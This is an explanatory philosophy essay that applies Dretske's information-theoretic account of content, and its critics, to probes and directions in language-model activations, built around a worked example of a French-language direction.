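# Information-theoretic theories of content applied to neural network activations

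## What it means for an activation to carry information

Information-theoretic theories of content are philosophical accounts of how one thing can be about another. Proponents start from the fact that some states of the world depend on others, as smoke depends on fire or the rings in a stump depend on the tree's age, and try to explain meaning in terms of these dependences. The more ambitious also try to explain belief and knowledge this way. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the approach its best-known form in 1981, drawing on the mathematical theory of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948.

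Philosophers developed these theories for instruments, animals and people. Researchers who study neural networks now face much the same problem of explaining what it means for something to carry information. They routinely train a small model, called a probe, to recover some fact about a network's input from the numbers the network computes along the way. The fact might be the language of a text, or which squares of a game board are occupied. When the probe succeeds, they say that the numbers carry, encode or represent the fact, which raises the question of what sense of "carry" applies.

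### Gauges and tracks

Tracks in the snow carry information about which animal crossed the field, and the needle of a fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank. Philosophers call this natural information, meaning what one state of affairs indicates about another through a non-accidental dependence, whether or not anyone interprets it. Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* traces the idea to what Paul Grice called natural meaning in 1957.

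A match between two things carries information only if it is non-accidental. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, imagines that A happens to telephone B whenever C telephones D. D's phone then rings every time A dials, but the ringing carries no information about A, because the match is a coincidence. Similarly, his thermometer carries the information that his room is at 72°F because it would not read 72°F unless the room were at that temperature. It carries no such information about another person's room that is also at 72°F, because it would have read the same whatever the temperature there. In neural networks, it is easy to mistake a coincidental match for information. If every French text in a small test set happens to be short, a quantity inside the network that tracks length will appear to track French.

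Natural information also cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts a patient's spots with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If the spots mean measles in Grice's natural sense, then Colleen has measles, whereas the sentence has the same meaning whether or not she does. Beliefs are like the sentence, so anyone who wants to explain beliefs in terms of natural information has to explain how they can be false. Dretske suggests an answer using maps. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake, because the job of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. So content that can be false requires more than dependence. It also requires a role or function that a particular instance can fail to fulfill. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points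 to the same gap, arguing that natural information is a resource in the world whose presence does not explain how any system comes to exploit it.

In research on neural networks, the word "represent" covers both things, which causes much confusion. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that on the loosest usage, which is fairly common in machine learning, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of it. They illustrate the drawback of this usage with someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image and so reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. But the flip loses no information, so the person's internal states depend on the scene exactly as much as anyone else's do, and measuring that dependence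 cannot reveal the mistake.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the steps in between. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in material from earlier tokens, and a small network transforms the result. The list for "sat" in "The cat sat" at first depends on that word alone, but a few layers later it may also depend on the fact that "cat" came before it. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer and position for a given input. Activations last only as long as the computation, while the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same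 from one input to the next.

An activation of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, and in a large model n runs to thousands. A direction is a fixed line in that space, written as a list d of the same length, scaled so that its own length is one. Projecting an activation a onto the direction gives a single number, the reading:

r = d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a reading of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (4, −3) has a reading of 0. The second activation is as long as the first but has no component along that direction.

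Researchers find directions in several ways. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computes one from 30 pairs of sentences, each pair with the same meaning in English and French, by subtracting the English activation from the French one at the last token and averaging the differences. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. They searched the openly released models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for directions that were strongly active on one of ten languages and weakly active on the rest, and found some, including for French. Erasing the top French directions from Gemma's activations damaged its predictions of French text more than its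 predictions of Spanish or Japanese.

A probe goes at the matter from the other end. The researcher picks a property, collects activations from inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and trains a separate model to tell them apart. The usual choice is a linear probe:

P(property | a) = σ(w · a + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The product w · a is, up to scale, a reading, so a linear probe is a direction with a threshold on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this work peaked in 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many properties they could recover from activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. A later result by Li and colleagues has attracted more attention from philosophers. They trained a network only on lists of moves in the board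 game Othello, and their probes recovered whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%.

Goldstein and Levinstein take success of this kind as strong evidence that activations carry information in the philosophers' sense. That seems right, but Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a probe detects the correlation between an activation and what lies upstream of it, and leaves open what the activation does downstream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that is available in a representation from information that has a causal use.

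### Shannon's measures

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, 100 in French and 900 in other languages. She has found a direction in one layer of a language model and counts it as "on" when the activation's projection onto it passes a threshold. It is on for 95 of the French prompts and 45 of the others.

| | On | Off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other languages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
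| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

As a classifier the direction gets 950 prompts right. (This sounds better than it is, since a rule that always answered "not French" would get 900.)

Suppose she draws one prompt at random. Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome s is:

h(s) = log₂ (1 / p(s))

The unit is the bit. One bit corresponds to halving the number of equally likely possibilities, so singling out one candidate from eight takes three bits. A French prompt, with probability 0.10, has a surprisal of 3.32 bits; a prompt in another language has 0.15. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the outcomes at the source S:

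H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂ (1 / p(s))

This gives 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. It would be a full bit if half the prompts were French. The figure is low because the researcher could already guess fairly well.

Mutual information is the average amount by which the reading R reduces that uncertainty:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

The last term is the entropy that remains after she sees the reading, averaged over readings. Of the 140 prompts that turn the direction on, 95 are French, so P(French given on) is 95/140, or 0.68, against a base rate of 0.10. The remaining entropy in this case is 0.91 bits. When the direction is off, the chance of French is 5 in 860, and the remaining entropy is 0.05 bits. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives 0.14 × 0.91 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 0.17 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 0.47 bits gives a mutual information of about 0.30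 bits.

Pointwise mutual information drops the averaging and takes one state with one signal:

i(s; r) = log₂ ( p(s | r) / p(s) )

The "on" reading makes French 6.79 times as probable as it was, and the base-2 logarithm of 6.79 is 2.76 bits. The measure is positive when the signal raises the probability of the state, zero when the probability stays the same, and negative when the signal lowers it. So "on" carries −1.49 bits about the prompt being in another language, and "off" carries −4.10 bits about it being in French. The average over all four combinations, weighted by their frequency, is the 0.30 bits found earlier.

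### Why an average is not a content

Shannon did not offer his measures as a theory of meaning. He called the semantic side of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which it is for an engineer choosing a code for a telephone line. Dretske argues that philosophers cannot adopt Shannon's averages unchanged, because what a signal carries belongs to that particular signal and "cannot be averaged". In his example, one message says that his grandmother had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. One can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but not the news they carry. Adams gives an example in which a firm selects Susan from eight equally likely candidates and a clerk writes "Tony" on the form. Each event generates three bits, but nothing on the form is about Susan's selection.

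The French direction shows the same thing. If it were reversed, so that it was on wherever it is now off, the mutual information would still be exactly 0.30 bits, even though "on" would then be a sign that the prompt is not French. A German direction with the same counts would also score 0.30 bits. Mutual information also averages over the two readings, which hides how different they are. Before looking at the original direction, the researcher is fairly sure that the prompt is not French, and her uncertainty is 0.47 bits. An "on" reading raises it to 0.91 bits. Measured as uncertainty removed, the information from the reading she cares about is therefore negative, and the only positive contribution to the average comes from "off".

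Dretske proposed a measure for single signals: the surprisal of the state minus the entropy that remains after the signal. For French and "on" that is 3.32 − 0.91, or 2.42 bits when computed from unrounded values. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objects that the second term is still an average over all the states that the signal leaves open. If a signal left the probability of French at 0.32 instead of 0.68, the remaining entropy would still be 0.91 bits. Dretske's measure would therefore still give 2.42 bits, although the signal would support French less than half as strongly. Pointwise mutual information, which Scarantino prefers, would drop from 2.76 bits to 1.68.

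Even the pointwise measure only gives an amount for a pair that the researcher has already chosen. The researcher could have asked about Romance languages, accented letters, or whether the next word will be French, and each question would have had its own number. Directions in real models can also respond to more than one property. In six layers of the smallest model that Deng and colleagues studied, the second-ranked French direction was also one of the top two for Spanish. They also found that a Spanish lead-in raised the Spanish direction's activity on a French noun, so the direction depends on the surrounding text as well as the word. Isaac (2018) is more optimistic that the mathematics can determine content, and tries to derive the content of natural signs entirely from Shannon's measures and a related one of Alan Turing's.

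The numbers also depend on the choice of prompts. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, insists that any such reading is a distribution over a population that a researcher chose. If half the prompts were French and the direction kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, P(French given on) would be 0.95 and the pointwise information would fall to 0.93 bits, without any change inside the network.

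### Where the views part

Suppose a French prompt turns the direction on. On Dretske's strict view, the reading carries the information that the prompt is French only if it makes that certain, and a probability of 0.68 falls short. On the graded view, which Scarantino defends, any change in probability is enough, so the reading carries information about whether the prompt is French and about everything else whose probability it changes. Marius Usher and Robert Rupert pick out as a signal's content whichever of its many correlates has the strongest statistical tie to it. Brian Skyrms and others model signalling as a game between senders and receivers. They tie content to how signals change probabilities, and some of them tie it to the states that explain why senders keep sending the signal and receivers keep acting on it.

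These philosophers would also describe the 45 false alarms differently. Someone who thinks the direction has the content "French" can call them errors, while someone who has only the correlation can call it imperfect but has no grounds yet for calling any single reading wrong.

Other disagreements become pressing only with neural networks. A trained network run without deliberate randomness computes the same activation every time it gets the same prompt, so it is unclear what the 0.68 is a probability of. Networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap, so it may be indeterminate what a reading along one direction is about. A probe may also extract a fact that the network never uses. Finally, Dretske's theory of knowledge holds that to know something is to believe it because of the information that it is so. If a model answers "French" because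 of the information in its activations, this theory raises the question of whether the model knows the answer.

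## The strict view: information requires a probability of one

The French direction's 0.68 is too low for Dretske, and so would 0.99 be. His 1981 definition has two conditions. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is an item at the source, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In the running example, s is the prompt, F is being in French, and r is the "on" reading. So the signal, combined with what the receiver already knew, has to make it certain that s is F, and that knowledge alone must not have been enough.

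Unlike Shannon's measures, this picks out a fact and not just an amount. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, discusses an example of Dretske's in which eight employees choose one of their number for an unpleasant job and send the manager a note with the name. Shirley is in delicate health, so they agree to write "Herman" if the choice falls on either Herman or Shirley. As it happens, it falls on Herman. The note narrows eight equally likely candidates to two, which is two bits. But "Herman or Shirley was chosen" and "Herman or Donald was chosen" are both two-bit messages, and both are true. Given the note, the first has a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 0.5, so the note carries the first and not the second. (Nor does it carry the information that Herman was chosen, although he was, and although that is what the manager will believe.)

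Strict information, like all natural information, is always true, but a statement can be true without carrying information. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, says he could assert every proposition about quantum electrodynamics along with its negation, and so utter as many truths as the experts do, without informing anyone of anything. A stopped clock can likewise show the right time without informing anyone of it. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives the example of a clock whose battery dies at 6:30 pm. If someone is equally likely to look at it at any minute of the day, the chance that it really is 6:30 pm when they look is 1 in 1,440.

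The probabilities must also rest on a lawful connection. Dretske argues that even if every sphere in some domain happened to be plastic, a neural state could carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the state depends on the shape, and the shape is only accidentally connected to the material. If a law connected the two properties, the state could not carry information about one without the other.

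Finally, information of this kind is objective. Dretske observes in *Epistemology and Information* that people could agree to change what the word "smoke" means but not what smoke indicates. Likewise, if an activation carries strict information about a prompt, it does so whether or not anyone has trained a probe on it.

### Three arguments against anything less

Why not settle for 0.9? Dretske has three arguments, and they are not equally good.

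One argument for requiring a probability of one concerns conjunctions. Suppose that 0.9 were enough, and that a signal makes it 0.91 probable that a prompt is French and 0.91 probable that it is a question. If the two facts are independent given the signal, the probability that the prompt is a French question is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that the prompt is French and the information that it is a question, but not the information that it is a French question. A threshold of 0.99 has the same problem, since two independent facts at 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.98. Only a threshold of 1 guarantees that a signal carrying two pieces of information also carries their conjunction.

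Dretske considers this result unacceptable. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes replies that it is "a standard and acceptable fact about probability". We do tend to trust a conclusion less when it depends on more separate premises.

Dretske's next argument appeals to what he calls the Xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy has lost nothing. Dretske thinks information could not flow at all without this, since it usually reaches us through a chain of intermediaries. Now suppose that C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable. The probability of A given C is

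P(A | C) = P(A | B, C) × P(B | C) + P(A | not-B, C) × P(not-B | C)

The two figures of 0.91 do not determine P(A | C) on their own, so we make two assumptions. The first is that once we know B, learning C makes no further difference to A, so P(A | B, C) is also 0.91. The second is that A never occurs when C occurs without B. The second term is then zero, and P(A | C) is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.9, each link in the chain carries the information, but the chain as a whole does not. Ten such links would give a probability of about 0.39.

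The size of this drop depends on the assumptions. If A had an even chance of occurring when C occurs without B, the probability would be 0.87, and if that chance were about 0.8, the probability would be 0.9. Dropping the other assumption can lower the probability much further. Suppose 91 percent of French prompts come from outside Canada, and a signal responds only to Quebec French. The signal guarantees that the prompt is French, and a French prompt has a 0.91 probability of coming from outside Canada, but a prompt that produces the signal almost certainly comes from inside Canada. The probability can't drop when both links have a probability of 1, because then C never occurs without B, and B never occurs without A.

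Suppes does not dispute the arithmetic. He says that information decays along real chains of copying, and that this is what we should expect.

The last argument is that if information is what gives people knowledge, any probability threshold below 1 is both too low and arbitrary. Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. If that is all you know about the ball, you do not know that it is red, so Dretske asks why we should suppose that you have the information that it is red. Even in a fair lottery with a million tickets, where each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing, no one can know before the draw that a particular ticket will lose.

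Dretske defines knowledge in terms of information, so he needs a closer tie between the two than ordinary speech requires. Suppes describes calling his lawyer, who is on vacation. The office tells him that they have information about the lawyer's travel plans but do not know exactly where he is. Suppes can infer that the lawyer is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast. This seems a perfectly good use of the word "information", even though no one in the example has a probability of 1 for the lawyer's location.

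The bag and conjunction arguments also count only against views that set a threshold below 1. They don't affect the view that a signal carries information whenever it changes a probability at all, because that view has no threshold that could be arbitrary. The Xerox principle is a more serious problem for this view, whose defenders have to either give up the principle or explain why it seemed so plausible.

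### Does anything reach one?

Critics of the strict view usually object that hardly anything satisfies it. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem, and Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, lists philosophers who have raised it over three decades.

Suppes objects to a textbook illustration in which the click of a Geiger counter carries the information that a source emitted an alpha ray. He says that no real counter is perfect. Experimenters expect some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. Only part of this objection applies to Dretske, because misses don't matter under his definition. It concerns the probability of the ray given the click, so a counter that missed half the rays could still satisfy it, provided that it never clicked without one. Similarly, the French direction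 fails the definition only because of its 45 false alarms, since the 5 French prompts that fail to turn it on don't affect what "on" carries.

Suppes has a better case with measurements of continuous quantities. Dretske says that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows what the pressure is. Suppes answers that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, since physicists have assumed for 150 years that every measurement has some error. Dretske could claim instead that the gauge carries the information that the pressure is within a range, such as five units of the reading. This works if the errors have a maximum size. But the usual statistical model allows errors of any size, though very large ones are very improbable, so no finite range has a probability of exactly 1.

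Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains representation by biological function, makes the same objection about animals in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001). She argues that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings is not available to it as strict information. She adds that Dretske often seems to use a weaker notion than the one he defined.

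Dretske anticipated this worry and replied that we always calculate probabilities against a background that we hold fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, and a prankster or a god could interfere with the needle. Engineers ignore these possibilities when they describe the meter as a noiseless channel, and according to Dretske they have to, because if every logical possibility counted, everything would be noise. He calls the fixed background the channel conditions. Epistemologists call variations in it irrelevant alternatives, and we set their probability at zero by the way we frame the question. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and probably dust, because those are not the sort of thing we are counting.

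I think most people will find this convincing about springs and gods.

It is less convincing about errors in ordinary use. Suppes points out that the theory of error exists largely to deal with errors whose causes nobody can identify and remove. These errors persist even when the instrument is in perfect order, so a list of the ways it might break does not cover them.

Scarantino uses a doorbell as a test case. Dretske's channel conditions include that the wires are sound and that no demon is pressing buttons. Given those conditions, the ring guarantees that someone pressed the button. But the ring does not guarantee that a visitor is at the door, because children sometimes press the button and run away.

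Dretske cannot easily add the absence of such children to the channel conditions on the grounds that they are rare, because one of his own examples counts against it. In that example, you watch Jimmy walk in, but he has a twin, Johnny, who looks just like him. Dretske says that if Johnny's arriving at this hour is a relevant possibility, you do not know that Jimmy is the one who has arrived, however seldom Johnny is back so early. So rarity alone does not make an alternative irrelevant, and Dretske gives no rule for what does. He admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in the choice of channel conditions, and argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same element.

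He could say that the answer differs by street. On a street where no children play this trick, the ring carries the information that there is a visitor. Elsewhere it carries only the information that someone pressed the button. This seems the best reply open to him, but it means that many doorbells do not carry the information people think they carry. It also requires someone to say where one street ends and the next begins.

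Millikan built that kind of dependence on place into her softer notion of information. In her example, which *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* retells, the same tracks are natural signs of quail in one area and of pheasants in the area next to it. An animal can learn from the tracks if it keeps to the right area, and the correlation there need not be perfect. But Stegmann reports that she later distanced herself from the idea, partly because it is hard to say which cases to count when working out a correlation.

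For a neural network, the researcher can take some channel conditions for granted, such as that no stray particle has flipped a bit in the computer's memory and that no one has tampered with the weights. The 45 false alarms are more like the children, because they are ordinary prompts of the kind she set out to test, and they activated the direction while everything was working properly.

### What the receiver already knows

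The k in the definition, which stands for the receiver's knowledge, raises a different problem. Dretske wants to explain knowledge in terms of information, so his account is circular if he also explains information in terms of knowledge.

Dretske answers that applying the definition repeatedly eliminates k. Suppose you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that it could have moved to only one other square, you also receive the information that it is on that one. But your earlier knowledge came from earlier signals, which carried their information relative to what you knew before that, and so on. Eventually, Dretske says, we reach signals whose information does not depend on any prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out the details.

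Dretske imagines a peanut under one of four shells. An investigator has already found shells 1 and 2 empty when a second investigator, who does not know this, joins her. They turn over shell 3, which is also empty. The first investigator now has the information that the peanut is under shell 4, but the second does not. Dretske calculates that she received one bit from shell 3 and he received 0.42. *Some Offhand Commentary* suggests treating the series of discoveries as a single extended signal. The probability that the peanut is under shell 4 is 0.25 before any shell is turned over, and 1 given that shells 1, 2 and 3 are all empty. This calculation does not refer to anyone's knowledge. It still assumes that there is exactly one peanut and that it is under one of the shells, which turning over the first three could not establish. A full recursion would have to account for that assumption as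 well.

Chater would rather leave k out of the definition. He says the two investigators are using different models of the source, one with two possible states and the other with four. What someone knows affects which model it is sensible to use, but it is not part of what information is. He also points out that a receiver in Shannon's theory is only a set of states with probabilities, which cannot know anything. This version suits neural networks better, since nobody has to decide what a layer "already knows". A researcher who wants to know what one reading adds to another can calculate the probabilities given both. But whether a probability reaches 1 now depends heavily on the choice of model. A researcher who leaves Spanish out of the list of possible languages may get a probability of 1 when one who includes it gets a lower value.

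Even without k, the definition needs its second condition, that the probability was lower beforehand. Chater imagines watching through a keyhole as the peanut goes under shell 4. From then on, the probability that it is there is 1, whatever else happens. Without the second condition, finding shell 1 empty would carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4, which is absurd.

A drawback of this condition is that no signal can carry a necessary truth, because necessary truths have a probability of 1 from the start. An activation in a model doing arithmetic might carry the information that the prompt asks for 17 + 25, but not the information that 17 + 25 is 42.

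### Laws and counterfactuals

Later in the 1981 book, Dretske explains what he means by a probability of 1, and Scarantino argues that the explanation amounts to a second definition. On this reading, r carries the information that s is F if some regularity of nature or logic rules out r's occurring when s is not F. This definition doesn't mention k, so it avoids the charge of circularity. It is also slightly stricter, because a probability of 1 allows exceptions that a law would rule out. For example, a point chosen at random from a line has a probability of 1 of missing the exact middle, but it could still land there.

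But the lawful reading makes the Stringency Problem worse. The correlation now has to be perfect and follow from a law, and philosophers usually expect laws to hold everywhere and mention no particular individuals. No law of nature connects a ringing bell with visitors to one particular house. In 1988 Dretske relaxed the requirement of a law and asked only for "some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation". The French direction meets this weaker requirement, since its correlation with French persists because the weights stay the same, but it still fails to qualify because the correlation isn't perfect. Scarantino objects that Dretske never dropped the requirement of a perfect correlation.

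Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin instead replaced the probabilities with a counterfactual. On their theory, one event carries information about another if the first would not have happened had the second not happened. They exclude cases where the second event could not have failed to happen, since the conditional would then be trivially true. Dretske's thermometer carries information about the room's temperature because it would not have read 72°F had the room been at any other temperature. The theory needs neither k nor a law. It also doesn't need a probability of 1, because the usual way of evaluating such conditionals considers only the situations most like the actual one, so a remote possibility of the thermometer malfunctioning makes no difference.

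This theory is unusually easy to apply to a neural network. A researcher can take a French prompt that turned the direction on, translate it into English, and run the model again, whereas nobody can rerun an afternoon to find out whether the doorbell would have rung without the visitor. If the direction is off for the translation, the original reading seems to have carried the information that the prompt was French. Most of the French prompts would probably pass this test, since the direction stays off for 95 percent of the non-French prompts in the sample. On the strict view, though, none of these readings carried the information.

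The difficulty is choosing which language to translate the prompt into. Deng and colleagues found French directions that were also among the strongest for Spanish, so a prompt might pass the test when translated into English and fail it when translated into Spanish. The theory's result depends on which language the prompt would have been in had it not been French, and nothing in the network determines that. Spanish is more like French, but English is the likelier alternative if the user is a bilingual Canadian.

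Hilmi Demir found a more formal problem. If a signal carries the information that B, in Cohen and Meskin's sense, then it also carries the information that B and C, where C is any other fact that would take a bigger departure from reality to undo than B would. In the thermometer example, B is the fact that the room is at 72°F, and C could be the fact that a bridge across town is standing. The smallest change that would make "the room is at 72°F and the bridge is standing" false is a slight change in the room's temperature, and the thermometer would then have given a different reading. So the thermometer carries the information that the room is at 72°F and the bridge is standing. But it doesn't carry the information that the bridge is standing, because it would have read 72°F even if the bridge had collapsed.

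Dretske's definition has this problem too, but only when the bridge is certain in advance to be standing. The conjunction then meets both of his conditions, while the fact about the bridge alone fails the second. If there is any chance that the bridge has collapsed, the thermometer does not make the conjunction certain, so it does not carry that information under Dretske's definition. It still does under Cohen and Meskin's, which drops the requirement of a probability of 1 and so loses some of the advantages Dretske wanted from it.

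### A higher threshold for French

The "off" reading does not meet the strict standard either. Since 5 of the 860 "off" prompts are French, it does not carry the information that the prompt is in another language. The "on" reading does carry the information that the prompt is one of the texts that turn the direction on, however miscellaneous they are. Similarly, the note with "Herman" on it carries the information that the group chose Herman or Shirley.

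But the direction gives a number, and the researcher chose the threshold that divides "on" from "off". Suppose she raises it until none of the 900 other prompts passes, and 60 of the French ones still do. In her sample, the probability of French given a reading above the new threshold is 1. The 40 French prompts that fall below it don't matter here, because the strict view requires only that every prompt above the threshold be French. So the same direction might carry strict information about French in its highest readings but not in its middling ones.

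A run of 60 high readings without a false alarm doesn't show that the probability of French is 1. If 5 percent of such readings were false alarms, a run like this would still turn up about one time in twenty. The researcher also picked the threshold after seeing the results, which makes the run less impressive. More successes would lower the plausible false-alarm rate, but no number of them can establish a probability of 1. A single false alarm would refute it, unless she can attribute the error to a failure of the channel conditions. To establish it, she would need a reason, based on how the network works, why only French could push the reading so high.

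She might also search for English sentences or nonsense strings that push the reading past the new threshold. If she found some, she would have to decide whether they could be ignored, as with the children at the door. Ignoring a string that only a deliberate search would find is reasonable if the model's users are writing ordinary prose, but much less reasonable if some of them are trying to fool it.

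## From nested information to a single content

Suppose the researcher works out from how the network operates that only French prompts can push the reading along this direction above her raised threshold. A high reading then carries the strict information that the prompt is in French. But any prompt in French is also in a Romance language, not in Japanese, and in either French or Japanese. If none of these facts was certain beforehand, the reading carries the information that each of them holds too. So even a perfect signal does not determine which of these facts it is about.

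Dretske calls this nesting. Fact A is nested in fact B when B carries the information that A. Dretske notes that whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, a parallelogram, not a circle, and either a circle or a square. The sound reaching your ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. By the Xerox principle, the sound also carries the information about the button. A sentence's meaning, however, does not include all the information it carries. When Herman says he won't come to a party, his remark may carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host, but it means only that he won't come.

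A square must be a rectangle as a matter of logic, but the link between the bell and the button depends on wiring and the laws of physics. An electrician could break that link by connecting the bell to a motion sensor. In a neural network, the weights play the same role as the wiring. A high reading in one layer may guarantee something about the activations in an earlier layer, but further training could remove that guarantee. Training could not break the link between a prompt being in French and its being in a Romance language, because that link is logical.

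A person can believe one fact without believing another nested in it, but a signal that carries information about the first also carries information about the second. Cohen points out in *Information and Content* that you can believe that the doorbell is ringing without believing that anyone is pressing the button. A child can also believe that a tile is square without having heard of parallelograms. So anyone who wants to build beliefs out of information has to pick one of the nested facts as the content of the belief.

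### Pictures and statements

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, approaches this task by distinguishing analog from digital form. On his definition, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it carries anything more specific about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. This differs from ordinary usage, in which a device is analog if it varies continuously, like the pointer of a speedometer, and digital if it has separate states, like a warning light that is either on or off.

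The statement "That is an apple" carries in digital form the information that something is an apple. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it shows that the thing is an apple by showing a red apple of a certain size next to an orange. You can say that two things differ in size without saying which is larger, but you cannot draw them without showing which is larger.

The definition also covers signals that are not pictures. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds only when a scene matches a photograph in every respect that the photograph records. When it sounds, the buzzer carries exactly the same information as the photograph, although it doesn't resemble the scene. The most specific fact that a signal carries about its source is in digital form, and everything else it carries is in analog form. For a photograph, stating that most specific fact would take an enormously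 long sentence.

Dretske calls the step from analog to digital form digitalization, and illustrates it with a device for novice drivers. A speedometer registers a car's speed as one of 100 equally likely values, from 0 to 99 mph, so its pointer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The pointer's position controls four tones that tell the driver which gear to use:

| Tone | Speed (mph) | Number of speeds | Bits carried |
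|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–14 | 15 | 2.74 |
| Second | 15–24 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Third | 25–49 | 25 | 2.00 |
| Highest | 50–99 | 50 | 1.00 |

At 43 mph the driver hears the third tone, which carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49. The pointer carries that information too, but only because it carries the more specific information that the speed is 43. On average the tones carry about 1.74 bits, so nearly three quarters of the information is lost. In exchange, the device responds the same way to 32 mph and 43 mph.

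Dretske thinks that recognition always requires a loss of this kind. To recognise the letter A, a program has to discard differences in size, font and orientation so that it responds to every A alike. If it passed on everything it received, it would be a sophisticated transducer and would not have recognised anything. Dretske also cites experiments in which George Sperling flashed an array of nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds. People could identify only three or four, but a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone could determine which ones. So information about most of the array must still have been available, even though people could form judgements about only a little of it. Learning to recognise something also need not change the information a person receives. A sharp-eyed child may receive more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher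 does, but she cannot yet extract the fact that it is a daffodil.

But digitalization is not enough for recognition. Dretske says the device with the tones does not know how fast the car is going and stresses that it cannot learn to sort speeds in any other way.

Chater objects that whether a signal is analog or digital depends on which possibilities we list. If we treat the four ranges as the only states the car can be in, the pointer carries nothing more specific than the tones do, so it too carries the range in digital form. He concludes that we can move Dretske's line between perception and cognition almost at will. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find that line in nature, but it matters less for comparing two stages of one process, because the tones discard detail whenever we list different speeds within a range as separate possibilities.

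### The most specific fact

On Dretske's rule, as Cohen states it, a signal has the content that p if it carries the information that p and carries no other information in which p is nested. The third tone therefore has the content that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph. It also carries the information that the car is moving, but this is not its content because it is nested in the information about the speed range.

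This rule might seem to pick out something too close to home. When you hear a doorbell, your experience carries information about the vibration of your eardrum, and the fact that the bell is ringing is nested in that. Dretske's answer, as Adams reports it, is partly that many different routes lead from the bell to the experience. The experience then carries definite information about the bell, but about anything nearer it carries only that one of several things happened. The same answer would stop a reading in layer 20 of a network from being about layer 19, provided that many different activations in layer 19 could have produced it. (A critic could reply that "one of several things happened" is information too.)

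The full activation is like the speedometer's pointer, and the thresholded reading of the French direction is like a tone. Suppose the researcher's 1,000 prompts are all different and she draws one at random. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If, as recent work on language models suggests, different prompts almost always produce different activations, the full activation carries all of this information, including the prompt's topic, its length, whether it is a question, and every word.

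Projecting the activation onto the direction discards everything at right angles to it, so a French recipe and a French weather report can give the same reading. Applying the threshold then discards the strength of the reading. With the original threshold, "on" narrows 1,000 prompts to 140, which provides 2.84 bits. Singling out the 100 French prompts takes 3.32 bits, so "on" retains too little to carry the information that the prompt is French.

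With the raised threshold, a high reading narrows the 1,000 prompts to 60, all of them French, and so carries 4.06 bits, more than French requires. The most specific fact it carries about the prompt is that it is one of the French texts that produce a high reading. If those texts were all long passages of formal prose, the reading would carry that fact too, and would carry French only in analog form. The 40 French prompts below the threshold did not affect what a high reading carries, but they do affect its content. To have the content "French" under Dretske's rule, the reading would have to be high for every French prompt and for nothing else.

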